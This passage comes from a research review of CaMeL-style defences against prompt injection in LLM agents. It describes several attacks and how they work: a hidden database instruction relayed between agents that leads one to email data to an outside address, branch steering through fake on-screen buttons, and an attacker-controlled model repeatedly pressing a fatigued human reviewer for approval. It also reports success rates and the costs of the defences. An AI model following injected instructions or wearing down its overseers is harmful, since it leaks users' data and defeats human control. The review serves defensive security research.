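Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including CaMeL co-designer Ilia Shumailov, respond to both criticisms in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). They accept the first, acknowledge that their extension of CaMeL inherits the flaw, and call for better tracking. The second doesn't apply to their extension because it doesn't retry failed plans.

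Their own study exposed a more basic gap, in which untrusted text became trusted when one agent passed it to another. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included that instruction in the summary it passed to the messaging agent. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email.

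The repair sends instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In 949 attack trials on each of five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0% with the repair. The attacks came from AgentDojo and never worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection, so the argument from the repair's design is better evidence that it works than the zero success rate. That argument applies only to agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each takes instructions from a single parent.

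Another weakness affects agents that operate a computer screen. The planner can't predict what a web page will display, so its plan has to include alternatives, such as one branch for an error message and another for a confirmation button. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to this setting, warns of "branch steering", in which an attacker uses something such as a fake button to lead the agent into a dangerous branch that the plan already contains. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that such attacks succeeded in 87.8% of 74 test cases against this version of CaMeL, and in 90.5% against an ordinary agent. The guarantee that the agent never leaves its plan still held, but it gave almost no protection against this attack.

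Zingrillo, Shumailov and colleagues propose COBRA, a design that sets in advance where each branch may send data and which values it may use. Ordinary code then checks the resulting web requests. COBRA blocked all 199 attack cases in their benchmark and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness. On four older benchmarks, it blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks. It doesn't check whether the condition for taking a branch is true, and it doesn't count permitted requests, so it might let an authorised payment go out twice.

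Garby and colleagues also object to FIDES's exception for yes-or-no answers, because a reviewer can't tell whether a particular answer leaked something. Costa and colleagues had left the exception out of their tests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises CaMeL's use of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make plans hard to analyse before they run. CaMeLoT partly addresses this by analysing plans before they run, but it has to treat any uncertain data as untrusted.

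Independent attacks on these designs are still rare. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tests only Progent and leaves CaMeL for future work.

### The cost in usefulness

In the original evaluation of CaMeL, an agent using it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests have usually found a larger gap, which has two causes.

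The first is planning without seeing the data, which Peters-Gill and colleagues measured separately by running CaMeL without any security rules on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 points across five models. It fell by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so the loss may continue to shrink as models improve. Separating the channels between agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average.

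The second source is the rules themselves. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of the 48 runs with the rules off and 18 with them on. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on all 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no injections. It completed 49, failed at 22 and blocked 26. A stronger model would probably help with the 22 failures, but many of the blocked tasks require what the rules forbid.

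Better rules can recover some of the loss. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the same GPT-4o agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's rules and 62.5% under rules based on where each piece of data came from.

Garby and colleagues tried a different approach in their own agent, Randori. Before it reads any outside data, the planning model can approve a specific piece of untrusted data for a specific purpose. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without this approval, the rules would have blocked both the attack and the user's task. CaMeL's designers exclude this case from the threats they cover. Rules about the origin of data can't solve it, because a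 genuine bill and a forged one come from the same file.

The software can ask the user to approve such actions instead. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to an agent's command line, points out that blocking actions without a way to approve exceptions can prevent harmless tasks. It also warns that complex rules are hard to configure correctly. Too many requests make people careless, so *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Microsoft's follow-up to FIDES, tries to reduce them. Its planner, which takes the rules into account, needed less human intervention than FIDES and completed a similar or larger share of tasks.

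Approval works poorly as the only safeguard. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who initially misses about one harmful request in ten and becomes less careful as requests accumulate. Without a monitor, an attacker who controlled the model and kept asking always eventually got a severe action approved. Automatically refusing every request after the first in each episode cut the attacker's success rate to 17%. With the strictest monitor in front of the reviewer, no severe action got through, with or without that limit.
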